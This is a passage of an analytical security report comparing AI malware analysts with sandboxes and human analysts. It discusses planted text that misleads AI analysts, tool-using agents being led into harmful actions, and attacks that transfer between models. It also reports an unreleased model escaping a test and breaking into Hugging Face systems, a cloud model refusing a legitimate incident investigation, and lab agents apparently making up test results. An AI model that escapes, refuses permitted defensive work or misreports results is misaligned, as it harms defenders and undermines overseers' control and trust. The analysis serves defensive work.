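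All of these companies sell security products. Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a post on the company's blog, calls the technique the next frontier of malware, and ESET's account ends by recommending the kind of monitoring service that ESET sells. Cisco, which owns Talos, benefits if customers keep trusting AI tools. These commercial interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but the forecasts all rest on an analogy with older tools, and AI analysts differ from those tools in several ways.

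| | Sandbox | Human analyst | AI analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a false explanation in the file mislead it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it refuse certain subjects? | No | Rarely | Yes, and attackers know many of them |
| Can it recognise manipulation? | Only known tricks | Yes | Sometimes |
| Can a mistake become an action? | Mostly inside a disposable machine | Yes | Yes, if it has tools |
| Do many defenders share it? | Yes, for popular products | No | Yes, for popular models |
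| How quickly does it change? | Over years | Gradually, with experience | With each new model, often within months |

### Reading what the attacker wrote

A sandbox doesn't interpret names or comments, so a false explanation has no effect on it. Human analysts do interpret them, and Olympic Destroyer's makers took advantage of that.

Some of the best evidence on how AI compares with people comes from *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026), which tested three AI agents on 24 puzzles from hacking contests held in 2025. To solve each puzzle, an agent had to study a small program and work out a secret string, with up to three attempts. The best agent solved 19 puzzles, and the three agents solved 21 between them.

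When the agents failed, it was often because they trusted something misleading. In one puzzle, several agents studied a decoy function that the program never runs and gave the answer it suggested. The agents tended to explain away evidence against their first idea, and some kept following a plan long after it had stopped working. Human analysts make these mistakes too, as the early accounts of Rombertik showed.

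Puzzles that were hard for people were usually hard for the agents, with some exceptions. Every agent solved a disguised logic puzzle that only 2.1% of teams had solved, but none solved another that 3.5% of teams had solved. The agents assumed that a modified component in that puzzle worked in the standard way, while people could check its public source code. Contests often let teams use AI, so these percentages don't measure unaided human ability. The puzzle programs were also much smaller than most malware.

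Attackers can try to mislead an AI analyst with a false explanation, which never worked on earlier automated tools such as sandboxes. It's less clear whether AI analysts are easier to mislead this way than human analysts. Researchers could test this by giving both the same malware, with and without a false explanation, and counting how many verdicts change, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

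### Refusing on purpose

In earlier attacks on analysis tools, the closest equivalent to a refusal is a crash, which also leaves the defender without an answer. But toolmakers treat crashes as mistakes and fix them. AI companies build in refusals deliberately and tell the public which subjects they cover, so an attacker has a good idea of what might trigger one.

Refusals can also slow defenders down when no attacker has planted anything. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, but lost time. Most companies would find it harder to switch during an emergency.

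Attackers seem to have much less trouble. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) draws on logs that attackers' own AI tools left behind. Guardrails rarely stopped these attackers, and one who met a refusal switched to a model without such limits.

Refusals favour attackers for now, but this may not last, because AI companies could change their policies for defenders. Luta Security has called for defenders to get broad access. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse. If the teams also recorded how many refused files were malicious and reached a customer, they would know how much harm the refusals do.

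### Recognising manipulation

A sandbox can flag a known anti-analysis check, but the check may have an innocent purpose, as it often does in games. An AI analyst can read a sentence that calls a program harmless, compare it with the code and report that the two don't match.

Even fairly weak models can sometimes notice a false claim of safety. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes early tests on pieces of code about 1,500 words long, in which exaggerated claims of safety made detection more likely for most models outside the leading group. In Cloudflare's larger test, however, such claims lowered average detection in some conditions, so a model that notices a lie in a short script may still miss it in a long one.

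Attackers could gain less from copying tricks aimed at AI analysts than they did from copying debugger checks. Those checks spread partly because a failed check did the malware author no harm, whereas a planted sentence that fails may be the reason a scanner catches the malware. This helps defenders against crude text, but much less against a plausible false description.

If crude text backfires, attackers should gradually abandon it even as AI analysis spreads. Fetterman has made Talos's search toolkit public, so other researchers could look for that decline. But attackers who only reworded their text to avoid the toolkit's filters would also seem to have abandoned it. Stronger evidence of backfiring would be scanners regularly catching more malware with the text than without it.

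### When an error becomes an action

Check Point questioned in 2025 whether defenders should trust a model that reads hostile files, decides the verdict and may also run commands on a customer's machine. If malware fools a sandbox, the operator gets a misleading record and wipes the sandbox. If it fools an agent with tools, the agent could delete a file or send data elsewhere. An agent that keeps notes could carry a false conclusion into later stages of the investigation. ESET warns that attackers might take over the unpackers and other tools that an agent calls.

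People can do the same kind of damage. The North Korean campaign against security researchers worked because its targets opened project folders on their own computers. But an agent may process thousands of files before anyone notices a problem.

Fixed rules outside the model can block unsafe requests, as they did in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. An agent's tools therefore favour attackers where the agent has broad permissions, and much less where operators restrict them. There seems to be no public case in which text in real malware made an AI analyst do harm. One incident with logs connecting text in a file to a harmful command would show that this happens in practice. The lack of one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since some companies may not keep the necessary logs.

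### Many defenders, few models

*The Safety Penalty* says security teams have handed the "brain" of their operations to a handful of providers. Shared weaknesses aren't new, since every Cylance customer with the same model had the same flaw. But competing products may now be built on the same language model, so a company that buys two of them may wrongly think it has two independent opinions.

Attackers can use these models too. Cisco Talos found the logs of several well-known commercial AI tools on attackers' machines, and Sophos (2026) found criminals selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Malware authors used to need private scanning services to test a file safely, but with ordinary access to a model, they can now test it against part of an AI analyst.

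An attack that works on one model may also work on others. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, reran 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Gray Swan tested AI agents in general, so the rates for malware analysis could be quite different.

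A model is only part of a product, however. Cisco Talos reported in August 2026 that it had compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found no clear winner. Changing the prompt could alter the outcome drastically. An attacker who tests a file on the model alone doesn't know what instructions the product adds, or whether a sandbox will also examine the file.

Relying on a few providers also leaves defenders exposed to decisions they don't control. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that experts fear AI companies would remove abilities defenders rely on if they expected to be punished for models that can find software flaws. According to AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*, many organisations had already seen a hosted model changed, restricted or withdrawn overnight. AISLE is a security AI company,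 so it has an interest in this argument, but the problem is real for any team without a second model ready.

On balance, shared models favour attackers, although a provider can fix a weakness for every customer at once, as Cylance did with its central scoring. The clearest evidence would be a file that got past several products built on one model but failed against products built on others. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison unless vendors disclose which models they use.

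### New models every few months

Four of the studies in this report, all published in 2026, used four different versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8. Sandboxes and virtual machines changed much more slowly, which gave malware authors years to copy a trick that worked. Text that depends on one model's quirks may stop working on the next model before many people have copied it.

A new model also hurts defenders, because it makes their old test results less reliable. Talos warns that providers update models unannounced, sometimes changing their behaviour subtly, and recommends repeating tests regularly. A trick that failed against one model might work against its successor, whereas an experienced analyst who has fallen for a trick will probably remember it.

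Replacing a model won't remove a weakness that all models share, such as reading instructions and evidence as one stream of text. Some companies may keep an older, cheaper model for triage because they have so many files to process.

The pace at which AI models are replaced seems to favour neither side, because it should shorten the life of tricks that suit one model but also makes defenders repeat their testing. Researchers could measure how well attacks survive these changes by running each new model several times on every file in the same collection of malware with planted text. The long survival of old sandbox checks would be a better guide to attacks on AI if the attacks' success rates stayed level across generations than if they fell. Researchers would also need to add new attacks from time to time, since models may improve only on text that their developers have already seen.

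### Cheaper reading and cheaper malware

AI has made reading code much less work, but people disagree about how far this undermines obfuscation. Early in 2026 a customer told the security company Quarkslab that obfuscation was finished, because an AI model had recovered the hidden text from one of the customer's protected programs. After testing the idea, Quarkslab concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either". AI can also help protect code. Researchers at Elastic used it to create new obfuscation that held up against the model they were testing.

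Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that AI has sped up malware development and that attackers use it to obfuscate malware and add harmless-looking filler code. Much of this was still experimental. In one program, comments probably written by the AI identified which code was filler.

Sophos found a more organised effort in June 2026, described in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*. An attacker linked to ransomware had set up a laboratory in which several AI agents, coordinated by one running on Claude Opus 4.5, developed and tested ways to evade three companies' security products. The laboratory's documents described growing success, but the available test data didn't support this, and Sophos thought the AI had probably made some of it up. Attackers who leave testing to AI can be misled by it, as defenders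 can.

AI also helps some attackers more than others. Talos found that novices could produce working malware but struggled to improve it, while skilled attackers gained a great deal. Sophos reports that some criminals still openly doubt that AI will change their work.

Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. Kaye investigates advertising fraud, where campaigns have grown from tens of apps to hundreds. Many of the new apps look mass-produced and share technical features. In that job, Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI. Unit 42's survey doesn't show large amounts of AI-related malware on customers' computers either, though its records are more than a year old.

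A rough calculation shows how the two trends might combine. Assume that a person's time to analyse one obfuscated program costs $100, and that a campaign has 20 different programs:

20 × $100 = $2,000

Now suppose that AI lets the attacker make 200 programs, and that an AI analyst reads each for $2.39, the average cost of Elastic's successful runs:

200 × $2.39 = $478

The defender still pays less than before, and would until the campaign reached about 837 programs, nearly 42 times its original size. That limit could be much lower, because the $100 is an assumption and Elastic's test used small programs. Failed runs would lower it further. But if the programs share features, as Kaye's fraud apps do, a defender may need to read only a few and can then search for the rest.

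Cheaper AI probably favours defenders when they have one difficult file and time to study it. It isn't clear which side gains more in mass triage, because attackers can increase both the number of files and the cost of reading each one. Companies that run AI analysts could find out by tracking their spending per correct verdict and the number of malicious files they receive that differ in more than their packing. If total spending rose while accuracy stayed the same, attackers would be gaining from cheaper AI faster than defenders.
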